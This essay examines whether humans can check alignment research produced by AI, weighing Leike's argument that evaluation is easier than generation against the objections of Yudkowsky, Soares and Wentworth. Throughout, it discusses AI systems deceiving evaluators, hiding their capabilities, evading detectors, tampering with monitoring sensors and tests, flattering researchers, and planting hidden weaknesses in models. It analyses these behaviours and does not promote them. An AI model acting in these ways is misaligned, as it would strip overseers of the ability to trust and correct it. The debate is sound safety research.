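# Can humans check alignment research done by AI? The doubts of Yudkowsky, Soares and Wentworth, and the replies

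## OpenAI's argument that evaluating research is easier than doing it

Alignment is the task of getting an AI system to pursue what its developers or users intend, even when nobody can check what it does. Several AI companies hope to hand much of alignment research to AI systems. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, wants to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. One reason, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), is that such a system could also do alignment research. OpenAI's rival Anthropic has the same ambition. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and recently joined its board, thinks no single current method has a better than even chance of controlling superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans at nearly all intellectual work. Patel (2026), summing up their interview in *Paul Christiano*, says the hope is that AI systems will find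 the solution themselves.

The plan to have AI do alignment research works only if someone can tell good research from bad. Suppose an AI system proposes a method for aligning its more powerful successor, and the method has a subtle flaw. If no one notices the flaw, even with help, the company will use the method anyway. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of disaster from advanced AI, and the alignment researcher John Wentworth argue that people would not notice until it was too late. Defenders of the plan reply that judging research is much easier than producing it. Jan Leike argued this at length in December 2022, when he led alignment work at OpenAI.

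In this debate, generation means producing work such as a proof, a program or a research paper, and evaluation means judging whether the finished work is correct or good. Evaluation works best when there is a ground truth, an independent fact to test the judgement against, such as whether a program runs or crashes.

AI companies already depend on evaluation when they train their models on human feedback. People compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people prefer, and the first model then learns to give answers that the second scores highly. OpenAI's *Our approach to alignment research* (2022) acknowledges a weakness in this method, which is that it assumes people can judge the work accurately. Where they cannot, a model may learn to "tell our human evaluators what they want to hear". Scalable oversight refers to methods that help people judge work they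 could not judge unaided, often by giving them an AI assistant. For example, OpenAI had trained a model to write critical comments on summaries, and people who read the comments found 50% more flaws on average. The comments helped even with summaries that OpenAI had asked people to make plausible but wrong.

### The minimal viable product

When OpenAI published its plan in 2022, it knew of no alignment method that would keep working however capable AI became, and thought that finding one was probably very difficult. It proposed to build a system that could make faster and better progress on alignment than humans can, and to have that system look for such a method. Human researchers would increasingly review the system's research instead of doing their own.

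In his essay *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike calls this system a "minimal viable product", the business term for the simplest version of a product that does the job. Developers would first train a model that does alignment research about as well as people do. The model would produce ideas, experiments and proofs, and people would judge them with AI assistance. Developers would use the work that passed to align a more capable successor, which would then take over the research.

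Leike lists several reasons why this first system should be easier to align than a general-purpose agent acting in the world. It can be worse than humans at most things outside its field. It needs no internet connection, long-term memory or goals of its own. It does not have to be fully aligned, because people should mistrust its output and discard whatever they cannot rigorously evaluate. This last reason holds only if people can catch the bad work. Leike also says that this work needs closer scrutiny than most AI output, because an AI system could gain power over people through research that shapes the next generation of AI. OpenAI concedes in its plan that the weakest models able to help might already be too dangerous if poorly aligned.

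OpenAI turned the plan into a large programme in July 2023. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) announced a team led by Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, with 20% of the computing power that OpenAI had secured by then. The team aimed to build a "roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and to solve the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence within four years.

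### From P versus NP to performance reviews

Leike holds that evaluation is easier than generation in a great many domains, and his first example comes from mathematics. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve reasonably fast, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check reasonably fast. A completed Sudoku grid is such evidence, because even a giant grid that takes ages to fill in is quick to check. The P versus NP question is whether the two classes are the same. Most computer scientists believe that they differ, and if they do, there is a large class of problems for which checking an answer is easier than finding one.

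This is the firmest of Leike's examples, but it applies to fewer cases than it seems to. The quick check works only when the answer is "yes", meaning that the puzzle has a solution. When the claim is that no solution exists, complexity theorists expect that there isn't always a short proof. Many safety claims are more like this second kind. For example, one bad action would disprove the claim that a system will never act against its users, but no number of passed tests would prove it.

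His other examples come from ordinary life. In any sport worth watching, he says, the crowd can tell who is ahead, though only a few people can play that well. Comparing smartphones is far easier than building a better one. It would cost companies too much to spend as long evaluating an employee's work as the employee spends doing it, so they evaluate it with much less effort. If those evaluations carried no information, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped the evaluations would outcompete the rest.

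Sport is a poor guide here because its rules define winning and a scoreboard displays it, whereas alignment has no scoreboard. The example of employees supports only the modest conclusion that low-effort evaluation beats guessing. Among consumer products, Leike himself notes a difficult case: buyers of nutritional supplements would need expensive laboratory equipment to check what is in them, and as a result the market is full of low-quality products. Wentworth has since put forward counterexamples of his own. The question is whether a reviewer of alignment research is more like a phone buyer, who can judge the product, or a supplement buyer, who can't. Leike says his examples point heavily in one direction, but he doesn't claim that they settle this.

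### What the peer-review figures show

Leike's closest example to alignment research is academic peer review. He says that writing a paper for NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, takes perhaps 1,000 hours or more, while reviewing it takes about 12, if four reviewers spend three hours each. Yet he reports that review committees agree 77% of the time on whether to accept a paper, and 94% of the time on the top-rated papers, which the conference picks out for talks ("orals" and "spotlights"). He calls this rate of agreement incredibly high.

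The figures come from an experiment that Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021) ran as organisers of the conference and described in *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*. They picked 10% of the submissions at random and sent each to two separate committees, without telling the committees. Of the 882 papers still under review when the first reviews came out, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203, or 23%, so Leike's figure of 77% agreement is right.

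But two committees that each reject most papers will often agree by chance. If each accepts a quarter of the papers at random, both accept a given paper with probability 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.25%, and both reject it with probability 0.75 × 0.75, or 56.25%, so they agree 62.5% of the time. The 2021 committees accepted slightly less than a quarter, which raises the chance agreement rate to 64.9%. The table compares the actual rates with the chance rates, and includes an earlier run of the experiment from 2014. Its last column gives the share of the disagreement expected by chance that the committees avoided.

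| Decision | Papers | Actual agreement | Agreement by chance | Chance disagreement avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject, 2014 | 166 | 74.1% | 62.5% | 31% |
| Accept or reject, 2021 | 882 | 77.0% | 64.9% | 35% |
| Top-rated or not, 2021 | 882 | 94.6% | 94.1% | 8% |

The 94% figure is the most misleading. One committee of each pair gave its top ratings to 29 papers in all and the other to 25, with only 3 papers in common. They agreed 94% of the time because both left out nearly everything else, and two committees choosing at random would have done almost as well. The organisers first put the improvement over chance at 3%. Their later paper, *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (2023), gives 8%, which matches the counts. More than half of the spotlights that either committee chose were papers that the other rejected outright, though a reader of Leike's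 essay could easily think that when one committee admires a paper, the other nearly always does too.

Leike also compares the committees' 77% agreement with that of the people who rated model outputs for OpenAI, who agreed with one another 70% to 80% of the time. But if those raters were picking the better of two answers, chance agreement was only 50%, so they beat chance by more than the committees did.

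Twelve hours of reading still gave reviewers real information about a thousand hours of work. A paper that one committee accepted had about a 49% chance of being accepted by the other, compared with about 15% for a paper that one committee rejected. Some of the disagreement was also harmless. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked the committee chairs about the split decisions, 48% of the answers described a borderline paper that could have gone either way. The experiment supports Leike's premise fairly well as a claim about how much effort evaluation takes, but it is close to useless as evidence that reviewers can be relied on to pick out the best work.

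Two committees can agree on a paper without it being correct, because both may be responding to features such as clear prose or a fashionable topic. If they share a blind spot, they will also agree about a paper whose error falls within it. The experiment had no ground truth to test either committee against, but in some cases one committee found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof or a flawed method, that the other had missed. Four papers that one committee had accepted turned out to have what the organisers considered a fatal flaw. Reviewers also take a great deal on trust, since they seldom rerun the experiments and see much of the authors' thousand hours of work only as reported results. With an AI author, it is doubtful whether that trust is warranted. Leike claims only that the principle holds for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS.

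### Leike's own exceptions

Leike acknowledges that evaluating something is not always easier than doing it. For example, anyone can write their own signature, but telling a real one from a forgery takes skill. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but it is very hard to tell whether a given string of data is an encrypted picture of a dog.

Two further exceptions bear directly on alignment research. The first is work designed to mislead. Someone can plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in its training, and a reviewer who had never heard of the trick would approve the training code. The second is code that might contain an attack. Programmers normally test a program by running it, but they have to review this kind of code first. Leike concedes that rewriting such a program could be easier than finding the hidden flaw. He cites Rice's theorem, which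 rules out any general procedure for deciding how an arbitrary program will behave.

Leike's remedy is to reject any work that comes without evidence. If a model writes code that depends on some large number being prime, and can offer no argument that it is, an AI assistant points out the gap and people discard the code, whether the model was right, mistaken or dishonest. Some of the discarded work will be good, but Leike thinks alignment research can accept that loss because it does not have to compete in a market. The policy works best where evidence has a standard form. He imagines an AI that proves theorems while a separate program checks every step, so that nobody has to trust the AI. The policy works less well against the planted weakness, because the reviewer sees no gap to object to.

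Leike also responds to people who would rather leave alignment to human researchers. He argues that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who found a true solution could not convince anyone else of it, and every developer would have to discover it independently. Relying on human researchers instead of AI would therefore not avoid the problem.

The point is fair against anybody who thinks human research is safe from the problem, but it doesn't show that evaluation is easy enough, since both routes might fail. It also leaves out a difference in the errors reviewers would face. A human researcher's errors are mostly honest and haven't been selected for their power to persuade, whereas training a model on reviewers' approval selects for work that wins approval. A reviewer who can catch the first kind of error may be unable to catch the second. Leike writes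 that optimising too hard for any measure of good alignment research will yield work that looks compelling but is fundamentally flawed. He expects such measures to be useful for a while before that happens, and wants researchers to improve their methods in small steps and replace each measure as it stops working.

Leike later moved to Anthropic, where he pursues the same goal. In his January 2026 essay *Alignment is not solved*, he writes that many current methods will no longer work as they do now once models act in ways people don't understand, and he calls this the hard and still unsolved part of alignment. He argues that people only need to build an AI researcher as good as they are, whose work they can still read because it is in their own field, and trust it to align later models.

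## Yudkowsky and Soares: no safe test before the one that counts

Leike's plan assumes that people who can read an AI system's research can tell whether it is right. Yudkowsky objects that the research has to work on a system more powerful than any on which people could safely test it. He made this argument in *AGI Ruin* in June 2022, six months before Leike's essay. *AGI Ruin* lists 43 reasons why he expects artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. AGI means AI at least as capable as people at most intellectual work. Nine of the reasons concern whether people can check what an AI system produces.

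### The first critical try

Yudkowsky's "first critical try" (item 3) is the first time anyone runs an AI powerful enough that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. Developers can learn a lot from weaker systems beforehand, but if alignment fails on the critical try, nobody survives to correct the mistake. Scientists usually solve hard problems by failing and trying again, and Yudkowsky thinks most of the danger comes from losing that option.

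Yudkowsky expects many alignment problems to appear only in more capable systems, which limits what researchers can learn from weaker ones (item 13). His example is an AI that behaves well in order to deceive its developers, which a system can do only once it is fairly capable. If this problem comes about halfway in the order in which alignment problems appear, around half of the problems will first appear in systems that may already be deceiving people. Researchers could try to provoke the later problems early, in the laboratory, but they would have to predict all the dangerous ones, reproduce them in the right form, and find solutions that still worked in the more powerful system.

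Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible. He writes that if a textbook from a hundred years in the future fell into our hands, we could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He also thinks human scientists could solve the problem themselves if they had a century and unlimited retries, but that they are not on course to solve it in the time available, on the first critical try. He would not simply ask an AI to write the textbook. Readers could believe the future textbook because it has a century of testing behind it, and they would not have that reason to believe an AI's version, even though it might contain the same words.

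Christiano replied the same month in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agrees that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but thinks researchers can learn a lot before then from experiments and failures. He accuses Yudkowsky of conflating the need to succeed on that try with an inability to learn anything beforehand. That is a little unfair, since Yudkowsky says outright that weaker systems provide information. They disagree about how much of that information will carry over to stronger systems. Christiano expects developers to keep training their systems as capability gradually rises, so that no alignment method has to keep working through one drastic leap in capability. He also expects AI to become useful for alignment research well before it becomes catastrophically dangerous.

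Christiano's view on this point has held up better so far. In April, the blogger lc (2026) went through the list in *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* and found that Christiano had been right about how companies would train and use AI, and that the sudden jump in capability Yudkowsky thought likely had not come. But four years of gradual progress can't rule out a rapid rise in danger later. One commenter replied that danger could stay near zero through several generations of models, even as capability grows, and then climb quickly once a model could tamper with its own tests and with the training of its successors.

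Christiano has a separate answer to the worry about late problems. He says researchers can study deception in advance. If they fail to solve it, everyone dies anyway, and if they succeed, they can go on to study the remaining problems. He concludes that the late problems hardly change the odds. This argument assumes researchers would know whether they had succeeded, which is doubtful because an AI that had become better at deceiving them might pass the same tests as one that had stopped.

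### Why approval is a poor test

Training needs a score, and Yudkowsky argues that no score reliably measures whether an output is aligned (item 18). When people award the score, an AI can earn a high one by doing what they want or by deceiving, corrupting or replacing them. People also make systematic mistakes (item 20), which don't cancel out over many ratings as random ones largely would, so an AI that learns to predict its raters also learns their mistakes.

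Looking inside the AI helps less than one might hope (item 27). Suppose developers train the AI until a detector for hostile thoughts no longer finds any. The training favours an AI with fewer hostile thoughts, but it also favours one whose hostile thoughts the detector misses.

Yudkowsky also argues that people can't foresee all the options a more intelligent system considers (item 28). Its outputs take effect in a world nobody fully understands, so people can't tell by inspecting them whether the consequences will be good (item 29). An AI that understands its own situation can also choose what it shows people in order to mislead them, including about how capable it is (item 31).

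Yudkowsky's strongest claim about checking (item 30) concerns what he calls a pivotal act, an action big enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His usual example is destroying all the GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He doesn't recommend this, and uses it only to show roughly how much power such an act would take. If people knew how to carry out a pivotal act, they wouldn't need an AI to plan it. The AI's plan must therefore rely on facts that people don't know, and without those facts they can't work out everything the plan would do. If they could, Yudkowsky says, the AI would have to be much weaker than humans in that field. He concludes that no output of an AGI could save the world and also be simple enough for people to check first.

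### Can experts check a research paper?

This argument is more convincing for actions than for explanations. People can often learn a fact from someone who knows it, and research papers exist for that purpose. A mathematician who would never have found a proof may be able to follow it in a week. Yudkowsky's reasoning shows that people could not have written the AI's paper, but they might still be able to understand it once they have it.

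Christiano reads Yudkowsky as claiming that people can't check various things, including contributions to alignment research, and calls the claim "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". In his experience of research and development, checking is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". In the 2026 reappraisal, lc adds that AI models had become much better than lc at finding weaknesses in software, but that lc still expected to understand nearly everything the models did if they explained it.

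Both appeals to experience are weak for the same reason. Engineers rarely judge a design by reading alone, because they can build it and see whether it works, and security researchers can run an attack and see whether it gets in. Christiano accepts that alignment is different. In the same post he agrees that companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so they won't be forced to solve it until too late. He also says that for some of the most important questions, people will have to rely unusually heavily on careful reasoning instead of feedback from experiments. Ordinary research and development is a poor guide to those questions.

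Christiano is also closer to Yudkowsky on whether people can check an AI's actions than on whether they can check its research. He takes seriously the possibility that an AI could tamper with the sensors people use to monitor it. The AI might exploit facts so unfamiliar that people couldn't recognise the tampering even if they examined its proposed actions for a very long time.

Experts can read an alignment paper, question the AI about it, and try its method on weaker systems. Reading and questioning should expose many errors, and AI systems could help with this. Christiano suggests training them to find compelling objections to one another's proposals. Experiments on weaker systems would expose further errors. If the paper is about existing systems, for example if it proposes a better way to catch a model cheating, these checks may be enough, and Yudkowsky's argument has little force.

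A paper claiming that a method will keep a much more powerful system aligned is harder to check. Yudkowsky gives the example of an air conditioner (item 36). Someone from the thirteenth century could study a correct design and still not understand why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on laws of physics that nobody then knew. But they could build one and feel whether the air was cold. For a method of aligning superintelligence, the equivalent experiment is the first critical try. So the experts could check nearly everything in the paper except whether its results carry over to the more powerful system. Yudkowsky's argument is good, but it rests mainly on the lack of a safe test, and much less on people's inability to understand what an AI tells them.

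Checking also takes time. A commenter defending Yudkowsky on lc's post pointed out that even if people could in principle understand a machine designed to destroy GPUs, they might need months or years to make sure it would attack nothing else. If an expert needs three years to check an AI's paper, the result will come too late to help a company that plans to train its next model in three months.

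### What researchers at DeepMind thought

In 2022, eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, went through the whole list, including the claims discussed here. Their colleague Victoria Krakovna published the answers without names in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments*.

| Yudkowsky's claim | Response | Points from individual comments |
|---|---|---|
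| Alignment must work on the first critical try (3) | All comments mostly agreed | Two called it misleading, for Christiano's reason |
| Many problems appear only in dangerous systems (13) | Among the most divisive | Researchers can produce examples in weaker systems |
| No reliable ground truth for "aligned" (18) | Among the most agreement | None |
| Human raters make systematic errors (20) | Comments mostly agreed or were unsure | The overseers may be smarter than the model |
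| Training against a detector teaches evasion (27) | Comments ranged from agreement to uncertainty | The result may be an aligned model instead of a deceptive one |
| People can't foresee all of a powerful AI's options (28) | Among the most agreement | None |
| People can't judge consequences from outputs (29) | Both comments agreed, one strongly | People may be able to judge the AI's reasoning instead |
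| People can't check a world-saving output (30) | Among the most divisive | Checking is easier than generating; "pivotal act" is the wrong frame |
| An AI can hide facts about itself (31) | Three comments agreed, one was unsure | Tools for looking inside the AI may help |

The team largely accepted that people can't foresee everything a powerful AI might think of, but split over whether people could check what it proposes. Accepting the first point doesn't rule out checking. A chess player may fail to see a grandmaster's move coming and still understand it once someone explains it.

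Krakovna warns that people often agreed with a claim but disagreed about how much danger followed from it, so high agreement doesn't mean the team shared Yudkowsky's pessimism. In a later note she guessed that the pattern still held, or had shifted somewhat towards disagreement, though she had not repeated the survey. She added that AI's ability to deceive seemed at that time to lag a bit behind its usefulness for alignment research.

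### Soares on theories and institutions

A good enough theory could make up for the missing test. Engineers understand the forces on a bridge well enough to trust its design before anyone drives across. In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (2023), Soares argues that AI has no such theory. Developers make models more powerful by training larger networks on more data, and they learn little about how the models think.

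Soares says that without a mature science, no institution can reliably tell real solutions from fake ones. He would be persuaded that a team understood its models if it could write by hand small programs that do part of what a model has learned to do, where nobody previously knew how, and if it could predict a model's strange failures before seeing them. If several such teams had competing theories, officials could listen to the scientific consensus and decide who should be allowed to build something more powerful. He calls that difficult but plausibly solvable.

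He expects something much worse. One company will point out how rarely its AI says bad words, another will report that its AI can't yet deceive people, and a third will promise to have a large organisation of AIs solve alignment. Officials will have no accepted theory for comparing these claims. They will find it hard to keep refusing permission when they can't say what is missing, especially since the people who want to go faster have money and status.

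Even a good theory might fail when it matters. Soares imagines testing a future dictator, Bob, by making him mock dictator of a town. Bob behaves well, but he knows that the townspeople can still beat him up or deny him the job. He would be in a different situation if he commanded a real army. Researchers could similarly try to convince an AI in the laboratory that it has a chance to seize power. But they could judge only by their theory whether the AI's state of mind matched the one it would have in the real situation, and that theory is what they are trying to test.

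Soares's second example is Newton's mechanics, which made very accurate predictions for centuries but would misdirect a spacecraft travelling near the speed of light. The signs of error were small, such as a slight discrepancy in Mercury's orbit. Soares partly acknowledges that the example is also encouraging, since Newton's theory is adequate for putting a satellite into orbit. He takes this as a reason to ask as little of a powerful AI as possible. Defenders of gradual progress could reply that each new model is more like the satellite than the near-light-speed spacecraft, but they would need some way of knowing when that had stopped being true.

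### MIRI's answer to OpenAI's plan

Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the plan OpenAI published in 2022, but they were glad it had published one. Their colleague Rob Bensinger wrote a post for them that December, describing OpenAI's approach as a variant of using "relatively unaligned AI to align AI". He wrote that publishing a plan makes a company state its crucial assumptions in one place, where others can look for mistakes. Yudkowsky had the impression that Anthropic and DeepMind had no plan. Bensinger challenged them to produce one, and challenged readers to criticise OpenAI's plan before Yudkowsky and Soares did.

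*My thoughts on OpenAI's alignment plan* accepted that evaluating alignment research is generally easier than generating it, at least for some kinds of research. It still counted evaluation among the plan's unresolved steps, because the measures Leike had mentioned seemed unlikely to catch problems that arise only at high capability. It also found no procedure for deciding when a more powerful assistant would be safe to build.

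Someone can therefore accept Leike's premise and reject his plan, because checking can be quick, as it was at NeurIPS, without being reliable. Psychologists could read one another's papers in an afternoon, yet they spent years building on findings that later failed to replicate. Some such mistakes would do little harm in alignment research, since many AI systems could pursue many ideas at once and abandon the ones that didn't work. A mistake about the method a company uses to align its next, more dangerous model would be much more serious.

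In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Soares and Yudkowsky argue against having AI solve alignment. Their main argument is that solving it would take an AI more capable than humanity's geniuses, and that nobody should trust such an AI before alignment is solved. Leike's plan avoids this circularity only if an AI with roughly human research ability is enough to get started, and if each model can then align a slightly better one.

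Their second argument, made in the book's online supplement, *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, is that humans "simply can't tell" which proposed solutions are right. They think a solution would probably require a far deeper understanding of intelligence than scientists have reached in seventy years of trying. An AI with that understanding would also be able to deceive researchers, who would then have to spot deliberate traps as well as mistakes.

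Catching a bad plan does not give developers a good one. They can keep rejecting flawed proposals and asking for more until the proposals become too complicated for them to find the flaws. Suppose every proposal is flawed, and reviewers catch each flaw with a probability of 90%, independently of the others. The chance that at least one flawed proposal gets through in 22 attempts is 1 − 0.9²², or about 90%. Reviewers could guard against this by stopping after a long run of flawed proposals, but Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that companies would. They find it all too plausible that an early AI would openly predict its own future betrayal, and that its developers would blame the training data and train it to stop making such predictions.

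The supplement argues that people can't judge alignment plans, and cites as evidence the plans that researchers already take seriously, which Yudkowsky and Soares consider poor. Humans wrote those plans without trying to fool anyone, and critics had years to examine them. This evidence is partly circular, since it counts only for readers who already agree that the plans are poor. The disagreement over whether people could check an AI's solution is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky, Christiano and the DeepMind team had all thought about alignment for years and still disagreed, so at least some of them misjudged an argument that humans wrote in plain English with no intention to deceive.

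## Wentworth's argument: a client who cannot judge the expert

While Yudkowsky's argument depends mostly on the lack of a safe test, Wentworth thinks the people checking an AI's alignment research would misjudge it even if the AI meant no harm, because they don't know what to look for. He has argued this in a series of posts since 2022, and most of the replies are in the comments underneath.

### Why a program that halts is a counterexample

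In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), Wentworth argues against the intuition, which people take from P versus NP, that checking an answer is easier than finding one. Problems in NP have easily checked answers by definition, so we can learn from them only that checking is easier than solving when checking is easy. Wentworth calls this "rather a less impressive claim".

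His counterexample is a program that halts, that is, one that eventually finishes instead of running forever. Writing one is trivial, since a program that prints a word and stops will do. But checking whether a given program halts can be impossible, because no procedure can decide this for every program.

Several commenters thought the example proved little, because a program with no loops obviously halts and the difficulty arises only with programs that somebody else has made complicated. One commenter preferred the example of a semiprime, the product of two primes. A huge semiprime is easy to make but very hard to recognise, though the check is quick if the producer also supplies the two primes. In both examples, checking is hard because the producer supplies no evidence, and Leike would reject such work anyway.

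Another commenter made a similar reply using a pile of sand. Suppose a customer asks for a pile more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.000001 inches. Checking its height would take very precise instruments, but the customer can ask for a taller pile instead. In the same way, a customer who can't tell whether a program halts can reject it and ask for one that obviously does.

Wentworth answered that this fails against an adversary. A producer looking for work that will fool the judge will deliver a pile that looks twelve inches tall but isn't, and the judge will have no reason to send it back. He added that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem. He expects that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one carried a death sentence. The commenter replied that nobody would feel competent to write papers under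 that rule either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching bad work.

That may be enough for most work, but not for Yudkowsky's first critical try, where one missed flaw could be fatal.

The commenter's better argument was that AI assistants could look for the flaws, and people would only have to confirm them. It is hard to tell whether a program has a security hole, because an attacker can hide one anywhere, but it is usually easy to confirm a hole once someone points to it. The commenter had looked at entries to a contest for writing innocent-looking code that secretly misbehaves, and thought laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had explained them.

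Wentworth replied that people would mostly fail to notice flaws too subtle for them to confirm, so the lack of known examples is weak evidence against them. The commenter pointed out that some flaws are harder to confirm than others. Researchers can look for flaws that take an expert ten or a hundred hours to confirm, and in software they can settle any dispute by carrying out the attack. This is a good answer because it replaces a question nobody can answer with one that researchers can study.

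Someone else in the thread noticed that this still leaves a gap, because confirming a flaw is much easier than confirming that there are none. A company can fix every flaw its assistants find, but it must still decide when to stop looking and use the method.

### Refrigerators and desk chairs

Wentworth and Christiano also draw different conclusions from everyday life. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth traces most of their disagreement about AI to Christiano's belief, as he understands it, that solutions are generally easy to verify. Wentworth gives that belief a roughly zero chance of being right.

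As evidence, Wentworth points to things in his own house, including his refrigerator, keyboard, carpet and flip-flops. He says that if he picked one at random and researched it thoroughly, he would usually find that it was bad in ways he hadn't noticed but would have paid to fix. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. When asked about chairs, he described sitting at a desk with the screen at an awkward angle. He would adjust his neck without thinking, and when it hurt later he would have to work out why.

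Three commenters drew the opposite conclusion from the same objects. One could tell that a water bottle was watertight and that a pepper grinder ground pepper, without knowing how to make either. Another had researched popular products and mostly learned about clever features, not hidden defects. A third said that a refrigerator's hidden flaws matter to the argument only if building a better refrigerator from scratch would be easier than noticing them.

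Both sides can be right about refrigerators, because shoppers get a far better one than they could build but a worse one than they would choose if they knew more. Getting something better than they could build is a good reason to buy a refrigerator. Whether it is also a good reason to delegate alignment research depends on how much damage the unnoticed flaws would do.

Wentworth makes a better argument in his reply to another commenter. It holds even if most properties of an AI are easy to verify, as long as one that people's survival depends on is hard to verify. His candidates include whether the AI is strategically deceptive, whether it will build another AI, and whether its concepts of "human" and "dead" match ours in new situations. A refrigerator that hums may still be a good buy, but an alignment method that gets one of these properties wrong could be worse than no method, because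 people would trust it.

Christiano did not join the discussion, and several commenters disputed Wentworth's account of him. One said that Christiano thinks it is hard to verify whether a job candidate is good, and that he hires well because of this. Another argued that the case for delegating alignment research barely depends on checking being easy. This commenter imagined that people have an AI twice as smart as they are and must align one four times as smart. They are surely better off with the first AI's help if it is aligned, and if it is misaligned, more research by humans alone probably won't save them anyway.

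That argument leaves out an AI that means no harm but is bad at alignment research. If people believed what it told them, they might be worse off than they would be without it.

### The seven red lines

Wentworth had explained how that could happen in *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?* (2023). He begins with a comedy video called *The Expert*, in which a client orders seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink. The expert explains that nobody can draw this, but the client concludes that it is possible in principle. Wentworth says that people who ask an AI to solve alignment would be the client, and "probably a very ignorant one".

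A client who can't judge expert work has trouble even choosing an expert. Wentworth quotes the programmer and investor Paul Graham, who says that people without good taste can't recognise a good designer, even from a portfolio. Developers who train an AI on human ratings have the same problem. If the raters can't tell an expert's writing on alignment from a confident amateur's, they can't reliably reward the expert's.

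The client may also misunderstand the answer. Wentworth imagines a boss asking GPT-3, an early language model, whether people would like the results of a plan it has just suggested. A colleague inspects the model's internal workings and correctly reports that it isn't trying to deceive anyone. It is only predicting what text usually follows such a question on the internet. The boss then trusts the answer, although it has nothing to do with whether the plan is good. Later models are much better at answering questions, and Wentworth expects real mistakes to be subtler, but people could still treat an absence of deceit as evidence that an answer is right.

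Wentworth thinks the worst part is that the client doesn't notice the failure. Engineers normally improve a design by seeing what goes wrong and fixing it, and they can't do that if nothing seems to have gone wrong. Even a visible failure may teach them little. In the comments on his 2024 post, he describes a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product that can't be tested many times. When the product fails, the worker who made the backup yellow connector still doesn't know whether the connector was any good.

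Better-designed tools can prevent some mistakes. Pilots of one aeroplane kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because the landing-gear lever was right beside an identical lever for the wing flaps. Adding a small rubber wheel to the landing-gear lever solved the problem. But whoever designs tools for overseeing AI research must already know which mistakes to prevent, and that takes the expertise the client lacks.

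Wentworth proposes that the client become an expert too, in aligning AI much smarter than humans. He doubts anyone will fully manage this soon, since no such systems exist to learn from, but he expects partial knowledge to help. For example, a boss who had thought about failures other than deception would be more likely to catch the mistake with GPT-3.

Defenders of Leike's plan can accept most of this advice, because the plan relies on human reviewers and would work better with good ones. The two sides disagree about whether reviewers can learn enough in time.

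A long review under the post complains that Wentworth ignores the main source of hope, which is that people can understand an idea more easily than they can invent it. Like Leike, the reviewer points out that otherwise nobody who solved alignment could convince anyone else. The reviewer suggests training an AI to explain its answers as helpfully as possible, but sees two difficulties. It would be hard to test whether an AI that explained other subjects well was also explaining alignment well. And a reckless company might ask its AI for advice, receive a reckless plan and carry it out. The reviewer concludes that a sufficiently cautious company might get some use out of AIs as researchers by moving one step at a time.

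The video supports the reviewer better than Wentworth. A patient expert could show the client within minutes that three lines on a sheet of paper can't all be perpendicular to one another. The client is foolish, but a good explanation can correct that kind of ignorance. Wentworth's argument is much stronger when there is no expert to give the explanation, as with aligning a superintelligence, which nobody has done yet.

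### Slop instead of scheming

Many safety researchers worry about scheming, in which an AI secretly and strategically pursues aims its developers don't want. In *The Case Against AI Control Research* (January 2025), Wentworth argues that they focus too much on it. He thinks the most likely route to disaster is slop, meaning AI output that looks fine at first glance but is wrong or empty.

In Wentworth's story, a company builds an AI that can greatly speed up research. Its alignment team uses the AI to work out how to align superintelligence. Nobody tries to deceive anyone, but the AI's proposal is slop. The team's experience is with much weaker models, and it can't test the proposal on a superintelligence without risking everyone's lives, but it still decides that the problem is solved. The company adopts the proposal and lets the AI improve itself, and nobody discovers the mistake until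 it is too late.

Wentworth expects that if researchers ask an AI to attack its own proposal, or to prove that it will work, the AI will produce arguments that sound good to them but contain subtle, lethal loopholes. An AI searching for something that will satisfy the researchers is likely to find a persuasive argument before a true solution, because persuasive arguments are easier to find. The AI's criticisms can still be useful when they expose a real flaw, since people can often confirm it. But when the AI reports that the proposal has survived its attack, the researchers must again judge whether an argument is sound.

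Wentworth describes other ways for the team to fool itself. The AI might flatter the researchers by finding clever reasons why their favourite ideas will work. Or somebody might examine the AI, correctly conclude that it isn't scheming, and take this as a sign that its research is good.

One commenter found it odd that an AI with the skills of an alignment researcher would write slop, since it ought to know it was doing so. Wentworth replied that a language model can imitate a mediocre researcher without considering what a better one would write. Even a model that knew about these failures might do nothing to prevent them, because its training may never have rewarded that.

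Another objection is that an AI that produces slop about alignment should also produce slop about making itself more powerful, and so would never become dangerous. A commenter raised this under *Anti-Slop Interventions?* (2025), in which the alignment researcher Abram Demski takes up Wentworth's argument. Demski answered that developers can quickly test the immediate effects of an idea for improving an AI. They discard the ideas that plainly fail and keep those that seem to work, including some that will cause trouble later. He compared this to watching a developer try an AI tool for building applications. The developer thought it was magic on the first simple examples but lost nearly all enthusiasm within hours. Demski expects later tools to impress people for weeks or months before the problems show.

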